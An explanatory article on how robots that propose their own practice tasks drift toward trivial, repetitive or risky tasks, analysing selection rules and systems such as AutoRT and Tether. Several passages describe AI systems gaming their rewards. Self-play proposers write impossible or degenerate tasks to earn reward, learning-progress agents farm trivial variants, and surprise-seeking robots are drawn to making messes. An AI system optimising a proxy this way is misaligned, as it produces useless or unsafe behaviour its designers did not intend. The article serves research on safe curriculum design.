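# Drift toward Trivial, Repetitive or Risky Tasks When Robots Choose Their Own Practice

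## How a robot sets its own practice tasks

Some robots choose what to practise. A program called the task proposer suggests a task, the robot attempts it, another program judges the result, and the cycle repeats for hours or days with little human help. The task proposer is usually a language model or a vision-language model, which takes images as well as text. The sequence of tasks it produces is called a self-generated curriculum, and recordings of the robot's attempts serve as training data. Roboticists call the whole process autonomous data collection or autonomous play, borrowing the word "play" from developmental psychology.

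The tasks in that curriculum depend on the rule that selects them, and such rules have side effects. Systems left running tend to settle on pick-and-place (grasping an object and putting it down somewhere else) and on a few familiar objects. Systems under pressure to find something new can move to odd and hazardous interactions. Drift is the general name for this gradual shift in the kind of task offered, which the selection rule causes without anyone having decided on it.

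### One cycle at one table

In *Tether*, Liang, Wang and colleagues (2026) ran a robot arm for about 26 hours in one small household scene: a table with a checkered cloth, a pink bowl, a toy pineapple, a wooden shelf unit and a cabinet. The system could choose only from six tasks that the team had fixed in advance. *AutoRT* (Ahn, Dwibedi and colleagues, 2024) describes a Google DeepMind system that writes its own task lists for mobile robots in office buildings. A system like that could also write tasks for the scene in *Tether*.

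Each cycle starts with a camera image, which a vision-language model turns into text. In one logged reply, Tether's model described an arm near a table, a pink bowl with a toy pineapple in it, and the shelf and cabinet behind. AutoRT's model returns a description and the names of five objects. The language model that proposes tasks receives only this text, so it cannot propose a task with an object the description leaves out, and it may propose one with an object that isn't there. Ahn and colleagues list such invented objects among AutoRT's weaknesses.

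Along with the description, the language model gets a role (a robot working in an office), a set of rules and a request for a list of tasks, ten if a person will operate the robot. For the pineapple table, the list might include putting the pineapple on the shelf, taking it out of the bowl, turning the bowl over, opening the cabinet and lifting the shelf unit. The rules make up a robot constitution, written in the prompts as plain sentences. Under these rules, the robot must not injure a human being, attempt tasks involving people, animals, sharp objects or electrical objects, lift anything heavier than a book, or attempt tasks that need two arms.

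A proposal filter checks the list before the robot moves. In AutoRT, the filter is a second call to a language model, with the same rules in its prompt. For each task, the model either names an executor or rejects the task and gives a reason. The prompt's worked examples reject peeling a banana, which takes two arms, and picking up a shadow, which is not a real object. The filter would reject lifting the shelf unit because the unit is too heavy. It would probably accept turning the bowl over, which breaks none of the rules. But that is the only task on the list that could end the session, since a single arm can hardly turn the bowl back upright.

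The executor is whatever carries out the task. AutoRT has three: a scripted routine that only picks things up; a learned policy, RT-2, that can also open things, close them, knock them over and set them upright; and teleoperation, in which a person controls the robot remotely. Before the proposer writes anything, the system chooses an executor at random and adds matching instructions to the prompt. For the scripted routine, the prompt allows only tasks that consist of the word "pick" and an object. The choice of executor therefore limits the kinds of task that can be proposed. The odds of choosing each executor depend mainly on staffing. When one person watches three robots, teleoperation is chosen less than a third of the time.

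Suppose the system chooses to take the pineapple out of the bowl. From ten human demonstrations of that task, Tether's executor selects the one that best fits the current image, matches points on the objects between the two, and adjusts the recorded path to fit. A vision-language model then compares pictures from before and after to judge whether the robot completed the task without disturbing other objects. The team checked all 1,946 attempts by hand to test these judgments. Of the attempts the model marked as successes, 98.4% were real, and it identified 89.6% of all real successes. The team deliberately put avoiding false successes ahead of finding every real one, because a false success contaminates the training data, while a missed one only wastes an attempt.

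Tether adds each success to the training set and to that task's count. It then draws its next target at random, favoring tasks with fewer successes. If the target can't be done right away, as when the pineapple is already in the bowl and the target is to put it there, the planning model returns a two-step plan that takes the fruit out first. *GUILD* (2026) prompts the proposer with a ranking of earlier tasks by how much each helped with the robot's intended job, and forbids repeating any of them. *Playful Agentic Robot Learning* (Zhang, Ge and colleagues, 2026) scores candidate tasks for novelty and for intermediate difficulty, where the robot sometimes succeeds and sometimes fails.

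### Why anyone wants this

Language models learned from text already on the web, but no such store exists for robot movements, as Zhou, Atreya and colleagues (2024) point out in *Autonomous Improvement of Instruction Following Skills via Foundation Models*. Laboratories have to make the data themselves, mostly by teleoperation, so the size of a dataset depends on how many hours people can spend at the controls. Autonomous collection reduces this dependence. In AutoRT, one person supervised three to five mobile robots at once. Tether turned 60 human demonstrations into 1,085 successful recordings, and people had to step in five times, for about a minute in total, not counting setup. Policies that Liang and colleagues trained on these recordings did about as well as policies trained on the same number of human demonstrations.

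A second reason is that experts demonstrate tasks going well. *Physical AI*, a survey of the field by Gao, Gautam and colleagues (2026), notes that such recordings rarely include the failures and awkward positions a robot meets once it works alone, and that autonomous attempts supply them. For example, Tether's robot repeatedly encountered the bowl lying on its side, a situation nobody would demonstrate.

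### From curiosity to language models

The idea is much older than language models. Zhang and colleagues trace it to developmental psychology, which describes how children at play discover which effects they can cause and practise near the edge of their ability. Developmental robotics, which studies how machines might learn skills in a similar way, turned this into algorithms. These usually used a curiosity reward, which the learner computes from novelty, surprise or poor prediction, without an outside task. Some algorithms instead rewarded learning progress, meaning the recent change in success rate or prediction error on a task. Others had the robot choose a target outcome and try to reach it, which is called goal babbling.

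Earlier systems explored spaces that their designers had defined in advance, such as a range of arm positions or a set of measurable object states. Language widened the choice of tasks, because a sentence can name any object in the room and anything one might do to it. In 2023, the agent Voyager used a language model to set its own goals in the video game Minecraft, and *RoboGen* had a model propose manipulation tasks and build simulated scenes for them. AutoRT applied the approach to physical robots, and SOAR, by Zhou and colleagues, added automatic success checks and retraining. *Towards Agentic Robots* (Qin, Wu and colleagues, 2026) traces this work through to Tether and later systems that steer data collection toward tasks with few successes or toward the stage of a task where the robot keeps failing.

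Zhang and colleagues' system uses one of the older measures, novelty, to help choose among tasks that a language model proposes. The novelty score is higher the less often the robot has tried a task. In older systems, novelty scores could reward any unfamiliar arm movement, but here they can only reward tasks the language model has written down. This excludes many nonsensical tasks, such as "open keyboard", which Ahn and colleagues got when they paired verbs and objects mechanically. It also means that the language model's habits in writing task lists pass into the curriculum.

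### Three drifts

A robot drifts toward easy tasks when a growing share of its tasks are ones it can already do or that require little of it. The usual measure of ease is the success rate, p, which is the estimated probability that the robot completes the task now. Ahn and colleagues gave their proposer five scenes and removed the prompt's line about what the user wanted. It suggested tasks such as picking up a glass and putting it back down, and moving a potted plant from one spot on the table to another. These tasks are feasible but would teach a robot little. The test covered a single round of proposals, so it shows where the proposer starts but can't show whether its tasks get easier over time.

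In drift toward repetition, a curriculum concentrates on a few objects or motions, and the end state is collapse. Varied wording can hide the collapse. For example, "move the orange to the plate" and "place the citrus fruit on the dish" describe the same movement. *On the Evaluation of Generative Robotic Simulations* (2024) audited three systems that generate simulated tasks and found repeated descriptions, as well as supposedly different tasks that had the same meaning and led to very similar trajectories. A check of the text alone can miss this repetition. *RoboGen* measures variety of meaning by how similar its task descriptions are to one another, but acknowledges that scenes, objects and the robot's actions can vary too.

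Repetition can be useful. Tether's robot repeated six tasks for 26 hours, and most of the policies trained on the resulting data performed almost perfectly. Too much variety can make learning harder, as it did with AutoRT's data, which had few examples of each task. Repetition becomes drift when it keeps the system from covering what it was supposed to.

Robots drift toward risky tasks when a demand for novelty leads to unusual interactions, some of them unsafe. In a small pilot, AutoRT's robots spoke a novelty score aloud after each attempt, and the human supervisor rearranged the room to raise it. By the end, tables were askew, recycling bins were overturned and objects were on top of chairs. A demand for novelty can also affect the task proposer. AutoRT's prompt for teleoperated tasks specifies "complex, creative, precise and dexterous motions". In one check of the filter, 14 unsafe or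 infeasible tasks got through, all of them from that prompt, and the human operators refused them. Ahn and colleagues attribute these tasks to the prompt's demand for variety.

### Narrow ability and narrow choice

A curriculum can be narrow without any drift, because the robot can do little. Zhou and colleagues first hoped their vision-language model would propose tasks freely, but its proposals included tasks like opening a microwave door beyond the arm's reach, so they wrote a list of feasible tasks for the model to choose from. All six of Tether's tasks are pick-and-place because the team wanted each task to end where another could begin. The surroundings also limit the tasks. AutoRT's robots mostly met office supplies and so mostly got office tasks, until the team began scattering toys, soda cans and other objects, selected afresh each day from a collection of more than a hundred.

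Robots' abilities are still limited. Qin and colleagues report that OpenAI's general-purpose model GPT-6 Astra had an average success rate of 22.48% over 42 tasks on RoboDojo, a simulated benchmark, ahead of every purpose-trained robot policy in the comparison. When the models carrying out the tasks are this limited, a proposer that sticks to simple moves might only be matching tasks to the robot's ability.

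Selection-driven narrowing can happen even when a robot's skills stay fixed. Suppose a robot succeeds at moving blocks with p = 0.8 and at folding cloths with p = 0.2. Given 100 attempts at each, it records 80 successes with blocks and 20 with cloths. The successes differ only because of ability, since the attempts are evenly split. If the system then divides the next 200 attempts in proportion to those successes, blocks get 160 attempts and cloths get 40, producing 128 and 8 successes. Applying the same rule again gives cloths only about 12 of the next 200 attempts, although the robot is no worse at folding than it was at the start.

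Changing the selection rule while keeping the robot and the room the same shows whether the rule is causing a narrow mix of attempts. If the mix stays narrow under every sensible rule, ability or surroundings explain it. In practice the causes reinforce each other. Gao and colleagues observe that, in a method that multiplies demonstrations, keeping only successful executions biases the dataset toward what was already feasible. SOAR retrains only on successes. A robot that learns mainly from blocks gets better at blocks, so after a few rounds a gap that began in the selection rule becomes a real gap in skill, and nobody can trace it back to the rule from a log of attempts.

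### What real hardware adds

In simulation, a bad choice of task wastes some computing time, but a physical arm can make only a limited number of attempts. Tether averaged one attempt every 48 seconds, or at most 1,800 in a full day, so each redundant attempt takes the place of another. Attempts also wear out equipment, and a failed one may damage an object or leave the scene in a state where the robot cannot continue.

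In early versions of Tether, the arm crashed into the furniture and dropped objects on the floor, so the team limited where the arm could go and put barriers around the workspace. The bowl still sometimes fell from the shelf and landed upside down, which caused most of the five interventions. Twice the robot accidentally righted it by squeezing it against the shelf. Zhou and colleagues put up plexiglass to keep objects from falling off the tables overnight. In *PlayWorld* (Yin, Mei and colleagues, 2026), the proposer checked for objects near the edge of the robot's reach and proposed moving them back to the middle.

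AutoRT's robots shared buildings with office workers, which complicated their practice. The robots paused when the force on a joint passed a threshold, staff removed unsafe objects beforehand, and a supervisor kept in sight every robot working outside a barricaded area. Google DeepMind's *Shaping the future of advanced robotics* (2024) says that prompting cannot guarantee safety, even when a model checks its own output.

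Hardware therefore also affects which tasks a robot chooses. A robot that must run all night without help needs tasks that leave the scene usable and have an outcome a camera can verify. Moving a pineapple between a table and a shelf meets both conditions. Washing a cup, Gao and colleagues' running example, has no simple check or reset. Some of the preference for pick-and-place is thus a sensible response to having nobody there to clean up. One way around this is to practise in simulation first. The system in *Reconstruct, Practice, Go Real* (2026) builds practice tasks and refines its skills in simulation, and it then succeeded in all 30 of its physical trials across three tasks. Liang and colleagues doubt that this carries over to cluttered rooms and complicated contact, where simulators are least accurate.

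### Kinds of evidence

Evidence about drift comes in four forms. Formal analysis of what a selection rule rewards can show which way a system will drift if the assumptions hold. Records of running systems show what happens on real machines over many hours, including the effects of wear, staffing and breakage. Audits of generated task lists, in which researchers read or measure proposals without waiting for a robot to attempt them, help separate the proposer's tendencies from the executor's limits. Controlled experiments, which change one rule and hold the rest constant, can establish that the rule caused the difference in results.

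## What each way of choosing tasks rewards

A rule for choosing tasks scores every candidate and has the robot practice those with high scores. If the robot's abilities stay fixed, the formula for the score can be used to predict where a curriculum will end up before running a robot. Much of the theory comes from simulated agents and from language models that set themselves problems in mathematics or code, because they can make many attempts easily.

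### Keeping what succeeds

The simplest rule has no explicit score. A language model proposes the tasks that its training makes most likely, the robot attempts them, and the system keeps the successes. The kept data shapes later proposals, either because the team retrains the model on it or because the prompt lists past successes as examples.

Suppose the first proposals are 80% picking, 15% opening drawers and 5% wiping, and the robot's success rates are 0.9, 0.3 and 0.1. Out of 1,000 attempts, it succeeds 720 times at picking, 45 times with drawers and 5 times at wiping, so picking makes up 93.5% of the successes. If the next proposals copy that mix, picking makes up 97.9% of the successes in the second round, and wiping falls below 0.1%.

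If a kind of task has share q and success rate p, its new share is q × p divided by the sum of q × p over all kinds of task. After t rounds, the shares are proportional to q × pᵗ, where q is the starting share. Each round multiplies the ratio of picking to drawers by three and the ratio of picking to wiping by nine, whatever the starting mix. Starting from equal thirds only delays the result, with picking reaching 89% after two rounds and 96% after three. With the original starting mix, the overall success rate rises from 77% in the first batch to 86% in the second and 89% in the third, so a team that watched only that figure would think the system was learning, although the robot has not improved at any task.

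*Self-Consuming Generative Models with Curated Data Provably Optimize Human Preferences* (Ferbach, Bertrand and colleagues, 2024) proves a general version of this for image generators that companies retrain on the pictures users liked best. When users choose among many candidates, each round of retraining multiplies a picture's share of the output by its appeal divided by the average appeal. This is the same arithmetic as before, with appeal in place of success rate. The output converges to the most appealing pictures the generator could already produce. Average appeal rises faster when appeal varies more, so much of the narrowing happens early.

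The proof assumes that the model can match any mix of data exactly and that a top-scoring group already has some share at the start. The second assumption matters for robots because a task that the proposer never writes cannot enter the curriculum this way, however useful. *Convergence and Stability Analysis of Self-Consuming Generative Models with Heterogeneous Human Curation* (2025) extends the convergence result to groups of curators with different tastes.

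Ferbach and colleagues also show that adding some reference data in every round keeps the model within a bounded distance of the best achievable mix. Quotas work on the same principle. In the robot example, if half of each new batch follows the original 80/15/5 split and half follows the successes, picking levels off at about 88% and drawers at 9%.

Vision-language models narrow in the same way in practice. Guo, Xi and colleagues (2025), in *Counteracting Matthew Effect in Self-Improvement of LVLMs through Head-Tail Re-balancing*, had a model answer visual mathematics problems several times each, kept the correct answers, retrained the original model on them and repeated this for five rounds. Although the problems were spread evenly over five difficulty levels, the easiest level made up 51.1% of the kept answers and the hardest had almost disappeared. The share of problems that the model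 always solved grew from round to round, while problems it solved one time in four dropped out.

Collecting more answers per problem helped only at first. After one round, a model trained with sixteen tries per problem beat one trained with four by 3.89 points, but after five rounds it was 0.39 points behind. *Mitigating Tail Narrowing in LLM Self-Improvement via Socratic-Guided Sampling* (2024) found the same shortage of hard problems in text-only mathematics. In the visual experiment, the list of problems stayed the same, so only the training data narrowed. When a robot also takes its next tasks from its successes, its list of tasks narrows too.

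The starting mix depends on the proposer. In *Toward LLM Self-Play Under Data Scarcity*, Yu, Mou and colleagues (2026) argue that proposers sampling from their own most probable text favor clean, familiar tasks, and that the loop then amplifies early biases in the reward. They also asked several language models for 1,000 queries each and estimated how many distinct kinds of query each set contained. Without examples, DeepSeek-V4 produced about 12 kinds and GPT-5.5 about 11. When the prompts drew on a pool of 175 example instructions, the figure rose to 29. Better prompting can therefore widen the first batch, but if later batches follow the successes, the same multiplication starts from that wider batch.

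### Counting attempts

Designers usually counter repetition with a bonus for tasks the robot has rarely tried. A common novelty score is 1/√(n+1), where n is the number of earlier attempts. A new task scores 1, a task with three attempts scores 0.5 and a task with 99 attempts scores 0.1. Adding 1 to n avoids division by zero.

*Improving Intrinsic Exploration by Creating Stationary Objectives* (2023) credits the inverse square root to a 2008 analysis by Strehl and Littman, and describes a coarser version that gives a reward of 1 for a first visit and nothing afterwards. The square root has a statistical basis, because the uncertainty in an estimated success rate also shrinks with the square root of the number of attempts. *Flipping Coins to Estimate Pseudocounts for Exploration in Reinforcement Learning* (2023) notes that in small problems, where a table can list every situation, the bonus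 strikes a near-optimal balance between trying new things and using what already works. *Unifying Count-Based Exploration and Intrinsic Motivation* (2016) cites a 2009 proof by Kolter and Ng that a bonus shrinking as fast as 1/n loses one of the standard guarantees of near-optimal learning.

A robot that always chooses the highest-scoring task from a fixed list ends up attempting every task the same number of times, give or take one, so picking can never dominate its practice.

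A language model isn't limited to a fixed list of tasks, though. It can always write a new sentence, which starts at n = 0 with the full bonus. If the system counts sentences, a proposer that only rephrases the same task will score 1 every time while the arm repeats one movement. To prevent this, the system has to group similar tasks before it counts them. *Computational Curiosity* (Wu, 2015), a survey of the psychology of curiosity and its computer models, gives three measures of novelty from the psychologist Daniel Berlyne: how often someone has met a thing, how recently, and how similar it is to things already met. A raw count measures only the first of these.

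Whether the system counts attempts or successes also matters. If it counts successes, a task that the robot can never complete stays at zero and always keeps the top score. Tether prefers tasks with few successes, which is harmless because people had demonstrated all six of its tasks. With a freely written task list, the same rule would steer the robot toward tasks it cannot do.

A count also doesn't measure whether another attempt would teach anything. Viteri, Gomezjurado Gonzalez and Barrett (2026) prove this in *When Do Intrinsic Rewards Lead to Exploration?* with an imaginary machine whose alarm will ring once after an unknown delay, or never. At the start, an agent must choose between inspecting the machine and playing with its display. Inspecting reveals whether the alarm will ever ring but leaves the display switched off. Playing shows the agent random digits and colors for as long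 as it likes, but the display follows a known rule, so the agent learns nothing from it. The agent cannot go back and inspect later, and no finite period of silence can show that the alarm will never ring.

With a bonus of 1/√(n+1) for each of four possible readings, every policy that maximizes the total bonus over 64 steps or more skips the inspection. After inspecting, the agent gets mostly zeros, whose bonus soon shrinks, while the display keeps producing several different readings. This result describes the best possible behavior under the formula, not what a particular trained agent will do. Over an unlimited period, every policy's total is infinite, so the formula can't rank them.

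### The pull of noise

Another family of rules rewards surprise. The learner predicts what will happen next, and its curiosity reward is the prediction error, the distance between the prediction and what its sensors then record. In *Large-Scale Study of Curiosity-Driven Learning*, Burda, Edwards and colleagues (2018) explain that this works at first because error is high in places the learner has rarely visited, so the reward draws it into unexplored territory. They also explain that the reward fails when an outcome is random, because the error never goes away. Even a learner with a perfect model of the world earns an average reward equal to the entropy of the outcome, a measure of its randomness, so the reward favors the most random events available.

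Researchers call this difficulty the noisy-TV problem, after the standard example of a television that shows static. Burda and colleagues tested it in a simulated maze of nine rooms, with a single reward in the farthest. An agent without curiosity never found the reward, while a curious agent usually learned to reach it every time. When they added a television to the maze and gave the curious agent an action that changed the channel at random, learning slowed drastically, although some agents still learned to reach the reward when given enough time.

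Burda and colleagues point out that a weak prediction model, or a camera that captures only part of the scene, can have the same effect as real randomness, because the learner can't predict what it can't model. *Beyond Noisy-TVs* (2025) also separates noise that is already present, such as a television that is on, from noise that the agent sets off itself by pressing a button. The second kind can be dangerous when the agent is a robot. If a robot tips over a box of screws, they scatter differently every time, and no amount of practice will let it predict where each one lands. A reward for surprise would therefore rank the spill above setting down a cup, which has a predictable result, so the robot could drift toward making messes even though nothing rewards messes directly.

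*Curiosity-Critic* (Bhaskara and Wang, 2026) compared exploration methods on a simulated grid of 900 cells. Each cell in one half always showed the same pattern of 200 black or white pixels, while each cell in the other half showed a new random pattern on every visit. Agents explored for 35,000 steps, in five runs per method, and were then tested on how well they could predict the fixed patterns. Guessing gives an average error of about 7.07. The agent rewarded for prediction error finished at 7.11, so it had learned nothing useful, and it had stopped visiting the fixed patterns within a few thousand steps. An agent that moved at random finished at 2.35. An agent with a visit-count bonus, which spread its visits over both halves whether or not they were learnable, finished at 5.59.

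The grid is very noisy by design, and a random walk does well in it because there are no obstacles. Bhaskara and Wang have not tested larger environments.

### Learning progress

A rule based on learning progress rewards only change. It should therefore give no reward for pure noise, which practice doesn't reduce, or for a task that the robot has mastered or can never do.

The change in error is harder to estimate than to define. In Bhaskara and Wang's grid, an agent rewarded for the drop in error after a single training step finished at 2.94, far better than the agent rewarded for raw error but still worse than random movement. The drop after one step is a noisy measure of improvement. Bhaskara and Wang got a better result, 1.86, by training a second network to estimate how much error would remain after full training and rewarding the agent only for error above that floor. An agent given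 the true floor reached 1.74.

Success rates have the same problem. Suppose a robot succeeds half the time at a task and isn't improving. If it makes ten attempts and then ten more, the two measured success rates will differ by about 0.18 on average, just by chance. A rule that rewards the size of the change will count this difference as progress. Simulated agents can average out the noise over thousands of attempts, but a physical arm makes far fewer attempts and often can't.

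*OMNI* (Zhang, Lehman and colleagues, 2023) uses a version of learning progress built for long simulated runs. It keeps a running average of the success rate, smooths that average again to get a slower one, and measures progress as the gap between the two. It gives extra weight to changes at low success rates. It counts losses as well as gains, so the learner returns to skills it is forgetting.

Even when learning progress is measured perfectly, rewarding it can keep an agent practicing trivial tasks. Zhang and colleagues give the example of an agent that spends its time rearranging silverware into slightly new configurations. The agent is rewarded for actual improvement at each arrangement, and when progress on one stops, it can move on to another.

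Choosing tasks by learning progress favors small variants of a skill the robot already partly has. Suppose that placing a fork one centimeter farther to the left rises from a success rate of 0.6 to 0.9 in 20 attempts, a gain of 0.015 per attempt, while folding a cloth rises from 0.05 to 0.15 in 200 attempts, a gain of 0.0005 per attempt. The fork task scores thirty times higher, and the robot can always create another by moving the target one more centimeter. The robot drifts toward trivial tasks while its learning-progress score stays high, because the rule scores each placement separately even though they all amount to one skill.

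Viteri and colleagues give a related formal example. An agent faces four unknown yes-or-no facts. One option reveals all four at once, and the other reveals three of them one at a time and never the fourth. If the reward is the total size of the agent's changes of belief, the complete answer gets 1.875 and the incomplete one gets 3, because three moderate changes add up to more than one large one. Rewarding information gained, measured in bits, avoids this problem, since the complete answer gets 4 and the incomplete one gets 3. So some measures of progress give a higher reward for learning in small steps, and others don't.

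Zhang and colleagues respond by having a language model judge, outside the formula, which tasks a person would find boring. The system multiplies those tasks' chance of selection by 0.001. The choice of tasks then depends again on a language model's idea of what is interesting, which needs to be tested separately.

### Rewarding the proposer when the learner fails

Some systems train the proposer as well as the learner. *Self-Questioning Language Models* (2025) describes one such method, asymmetric self-play, which OpenAI researchers developed for robot manipulation in 2021. The learner earns a reward for solving a task, and the proposer earns one when the learner fails. The proposer should therefore keep finding tasks the learner fails, and those tasks should get harder as the learner improves.

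If the proposer's reward is exactly 1 − s, where s is the learner's solve rate, impossible tasks earn more than any useful task. A hard task that the learner solves one time in ten earns 0.9, while an impossible one, such as "put the table in the cup", earns 1.

The 2021 robot system avoided this by having the proposer move the objects itself. The resulting arrangement became the learner's goal, so every goal was one that a robot could reach. A reachable goal can still be undesirable, though, such as a cup pushed off the table. Reachability is also no longer guaranteed when the proposer is a language model that only writes sentences.

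Another remedy is to give the proposer no reward when every attempt fails. *CompassPlay* (2026) describes a common reward of 1 − s, where s is the share of attempts that succeed, given only when the learner solves the task at least once and fails at least once. The number of attempts per task then affects which tasks the proposer learns to write. If the true success rate is p and the learner gets k attempts, the proposer's average reward is (1 − p) − (1 − p)ᵏ. With eight attempts, this is highest at a success rate of about 0.26. With two attempts, it becomes p(1 − p), which is highest at 0.5.

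A capable proposer can earn such a reward without teaching the learner anything. For example, "Toss the bottle so that it lands upright" may succeed one time in four however long the robot practises, and the proposer earns the reward every time it sets the task. *Toward Training Superintelligent Software Agents through Self-Play SWE-RL* (2025) argues that in games of this kind a sufficiently intelligent proposer has several winning strategies that teach the learner nothing useful. The reward in that paper turns negative when the learner never succeeds, but the paper still recommends strong grounding and limited self-play. *Scaling Self-Play with Self-Guidance* (2026) reports that the proposer does end up writing degenerate problems in long runs with language models, and it adds a third model to keep the problems sensible.

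Regret is a more principled measure. The regret of a task is the gap between the best score anyone could get on it and the score the learner gets now. It is zero for an impossible task, where both scores are zero, and for a task the learner has mastered. It is positive only for tasks that someone could do and this learner can't yet. In theory, if the proposer and the learner reach equilibrium, the learner can solve every solvable task, provided that any solved task scores at least as well as any unsolvable one.

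Nobody knows the best possible score, so systems have to estimate regret. Zhang and colleagues describe a common estimate, the best result seen so far minus the average result, and note that it can favor random tasks over learnable ones. Once the bottle has landed upright, its best score is 1. If it lands upright one time in ten however long the robot practises, its average is 0.1 and the estimated regret stays at 0.9.

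Other estimates can give high scores to impossible tasks. *Improving Regret Approximation for Unsupervised Dynamic Environment Generation* (2026) deals with this by setting the score to zero for any task the learner has never solved. This does little harm in simulation, where an agent can try a task thousands of times. A physical robot gets far fewer attempts, so the rule can discard a task that the robot could have learned. For example, a robot with a 5% chance of success per attempt has a 36% chance of failing 20 times in a row.

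### Aiming for the middle

If very easy and very hard tasks both teach little, a rule can favor tasks of intermediate difficulty. The usual score is 4p(1 − p), where p is the robot's success rate on the task. It equals 1 when the robot succeeds half the time and 0 when it always succeeds or always fails. The factor of 4 only sets the maximum at 1; *Training Stability under Adaptive Curricula* (2026) omits it and calls p(1 − p) learnability.

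The shape makes sense because many learning methods compare successful attempts with failed ones on the same task, and they have nothing to compare when every attempt ends the same way. The idea also has a precedent in psychology. Wu recounts Berlyne's view that people explore when stimulation is moderate, while too little leads to boredom and too much to withdrawal.

Methods differ in how narrowly they target intermediate success rates. *Anticipating the Consequences of Curriculum Decisions with Large Language Models* (2026) follows an earlier method that counts any success rate between 0.1 and 0.9 as intermediate. *Goldilocks RL* (2026) uses the square root of p(1 − p), where p is the success rate. Like p(1 − p), this peaks at 0.5, but it falls off more gently. *Playful Agentic Robot Learning* uses its own version.

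All of these scores depend on an estimate of p, which can be misleading when the sample is small. A task with a true success rate of 0.3 fails three times in a row about a third of the time. The estimate and the score are then both zero, and under a strict rule the robot never tries the task again. An average can also hide differences in difficulty. *Goldilocks RL* warns that a predicted success rate of one half may come from a predictor that can't tell very easy questions from very hard ones. If a robot always manages to put away blocks and never manages beanbags, "put away a toy" has an average of 0.5 and a perfect score, although neither version is of intermediate difficulty.

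The score also doesn't distinguish a task the robot is about to learn from one it has nearly learned, since success rates of 0.05 and 0.95 both score 0.19. It doesn't separate skill from luck either. When an outcome is either success or failure, p(1 − p) is its variance, which measures how unpredictable it is. Guessing a coin toss therefore always gets the highest possible score, which is another form of the noisy-television problem.

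A task's success rate can also stay low despite practice. *The Unlearnability Phenomenon in RLVR for Language Models* (2026) studied problems that a language model initially solved less than 10% of the time. With training, the model improved steadily on some of these problems but not on others, even though it had produced correct answers to those along the way. So a few successes on a task do not prove that practice will bring more.

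When the proposer is also learning, the difficulty it should aim for changes during training. *DARC* (2026) analyzes a simple model in which success depends only on the learner's ability minus the task's difficulty, and the proposer is rewarded most when the success rate is near one half. It concludes that training the two together is inherently unstable. This is partly because the proposer does best by matching difficulty to ability. If the learner's ability then rises by two units, its success rate on those tasks goes from 50% to 88%, and the proposer has to adjust the difficulty again.

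The thousandth task with a success rate of one half gets the same score as the first, so the score does nothing to keep a curriculum varied. Yang, Fu and colleagues (2026) argue in *Scaling Large Reasoning Models beyond Human Supervision* that tasks a system generates for itself are useful only if they stay diverse as well as solvable and relevant, which is a reason to combine the score with a count.

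### Four tasks on one table

Suppose a proposer offers a robot four tasks, and the system multiplies the novelty score by the intermediate-difficulty score and takes the highest result.

| Task | Success rate p | Earlier attempts n | Novelty 1/√(n+1) | Difficulty 4p(1 − p) | Product |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pick up a block | 0.95 | 200 | 0.07 | 0.19 | 0.01 |
| Open a drawer | 0.5 | 10 | 0.30 | 1.00 | 0.30 |
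| Put a cloth in the drawer | 0.05 | 0 | 1.00 | 0.19 | 0.19 |
| Balance a glass on the table's edge | 0.3 | 0 | 1.00 | 0.84 | 0.84 |

Multiplying novelty by difficulty gives the block a score near zero, so the robot no longer drifts toward easy picking. But it also makes the robot choose the glass, which neither score would have done alone. Novelty ranks the glass and the cloth equally, and difficulty ranks the drawer first. The glass has the highest product because it is both new and moderately hard, as are many careless task ideas.

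The robot would also keep trying the glass. If its success rate stays at 0.3, the glass's score falls below the drawer's only after seven attempts. About five of those attempts would fail, each dropping a glass on the floor.

The formula contains only p and n, and neither depends on how much damage a failure does. This matters little when a dropped block just stays on the table. Wu mentions that William James thought curiosity was closely related to fear, which turns an animal away from the risks of unfamiliar things. These scores have a counterpart to curiosity but nothing that steers the robot away from risk as fear does.

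Subtracting a penalty for danger can fix this, but only if the penalty is large enough. With a penalty of 0.5, the glass still has the highest score, at 0.34. A separate hazard constraint is safer because it removes the task before the system scores anything, so the system can't choose it, however novel it is. *Survive or Collapse* (2026), on language models that write their own coding problems, similarly separates the gate that decides which tasks enter training from the reward that shapes the proposer.

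With the glass gone, the drawer has the highest score, at 0.30. If the robot doesn't improve, it keeps choosing the drawer for 17 more attempts, after which the drawer's score drops below 0.19 and the robot tries the cloth for the first time. A person would have chosen roughly the same curriculum. However, the constraint only rules out the hazards it lists, and AutoRT's rules didn't cover turning over a bowl.

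### Exploring where mistakes are permanent

Most theory of exploration assumes that a learner can get from any situation to any other, so every mistake is recoverable. Cohen, Catt and Hutter (2020) drop this assumption in *Curiosity Killed or Incapacitated the Cat and the Asymptotically Optimal Agent*. They consider agents with a strong guarantee called asymptotic optimality, which means that in any world whose rules a computer could simulate, the agent's behavior eventually becomes as good as possible from the position it has reached. An agent that has fallen into a trap can still satisfy the guarantee by acting as well as the trap allows.

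Their theorem also assumes No Heaven, meaning that no course of action in the real world brings near-perfect reward forever. Under these assumptions, any given event will, with probability 1, either happen or become inaccessible to the agent. If the event is the agent's own destruction, the agent either destroys itself or loses the ability to. Cohen and colleagues call the second outcome incapacitation.

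The proof first shows that such an agent must keep trying every plan. Suppose it has tried some plan a few times and then given up on it for good. The agent can't rule out a world that has behaved exactly like the real one so far, but in which one more try would bring perfect reward forever. Its guarantee covers that world too, so it has to try the plan again, and the same argument applies after every further try.

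If the plan carries even a small risk of destruction, the chance of surviving shrinks with each repetition. At a risk of 1% per try, the chance of surviving 500 tries is under 1%. Cohen and colleagues prove a slightly weaker version of the result for agents whose guarantee holds only on average over time.

Cohen explains the idea with a question one of the three had as a child, which was whether he could fly if he jumped from high enough. An asymptotically optimal agent would have had to jump to find out. The child thought it unlikely that he would fly and didn't try, but it bothered him that he could never be sure.

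No physical robot has a guarantee covering every world that a computer can simulate, and most have a short list of tasks and a narrow range of motion. The theorem also gives no estimate of how long disaster takes. Some outcomes can be inaccessible to an agent without crippling it. Cohen and colleagues note that nobody would call a chess program incapacitated because it can't destroy itself. A barrier around a practising robot arm's table deliberately makes some accidents inaccessible.

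A weaker form of the argument applies to ordinary systems. Suppose the list of tasks is fixed, every success rate is constant and lies between 0 and 1, and the robot always picks the task with the highest product of novelty and difficulty. Every task then gets an unlimited number of attempts, because the scores of the others keep falling until the neglected task ranks first again. If one task carries a fixed chance of a serious accident, the accident will happen sooner or later. Real runs are long enough for this to matter, since an accident with a one-in-a-thousand chance per attempt has an 86% chance of happening at least once in 1,946 attempts, the length of Tether's run.

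The theorem doesn't apply to agents that aren't asymptotically optimal. Cohen and colleagues mention one such agent, AIXI, a theoretical agent that always acts on its best estimate of future reward. It may decide at some point that further exploration isn't worthwhile, which they find reasonable given their result.

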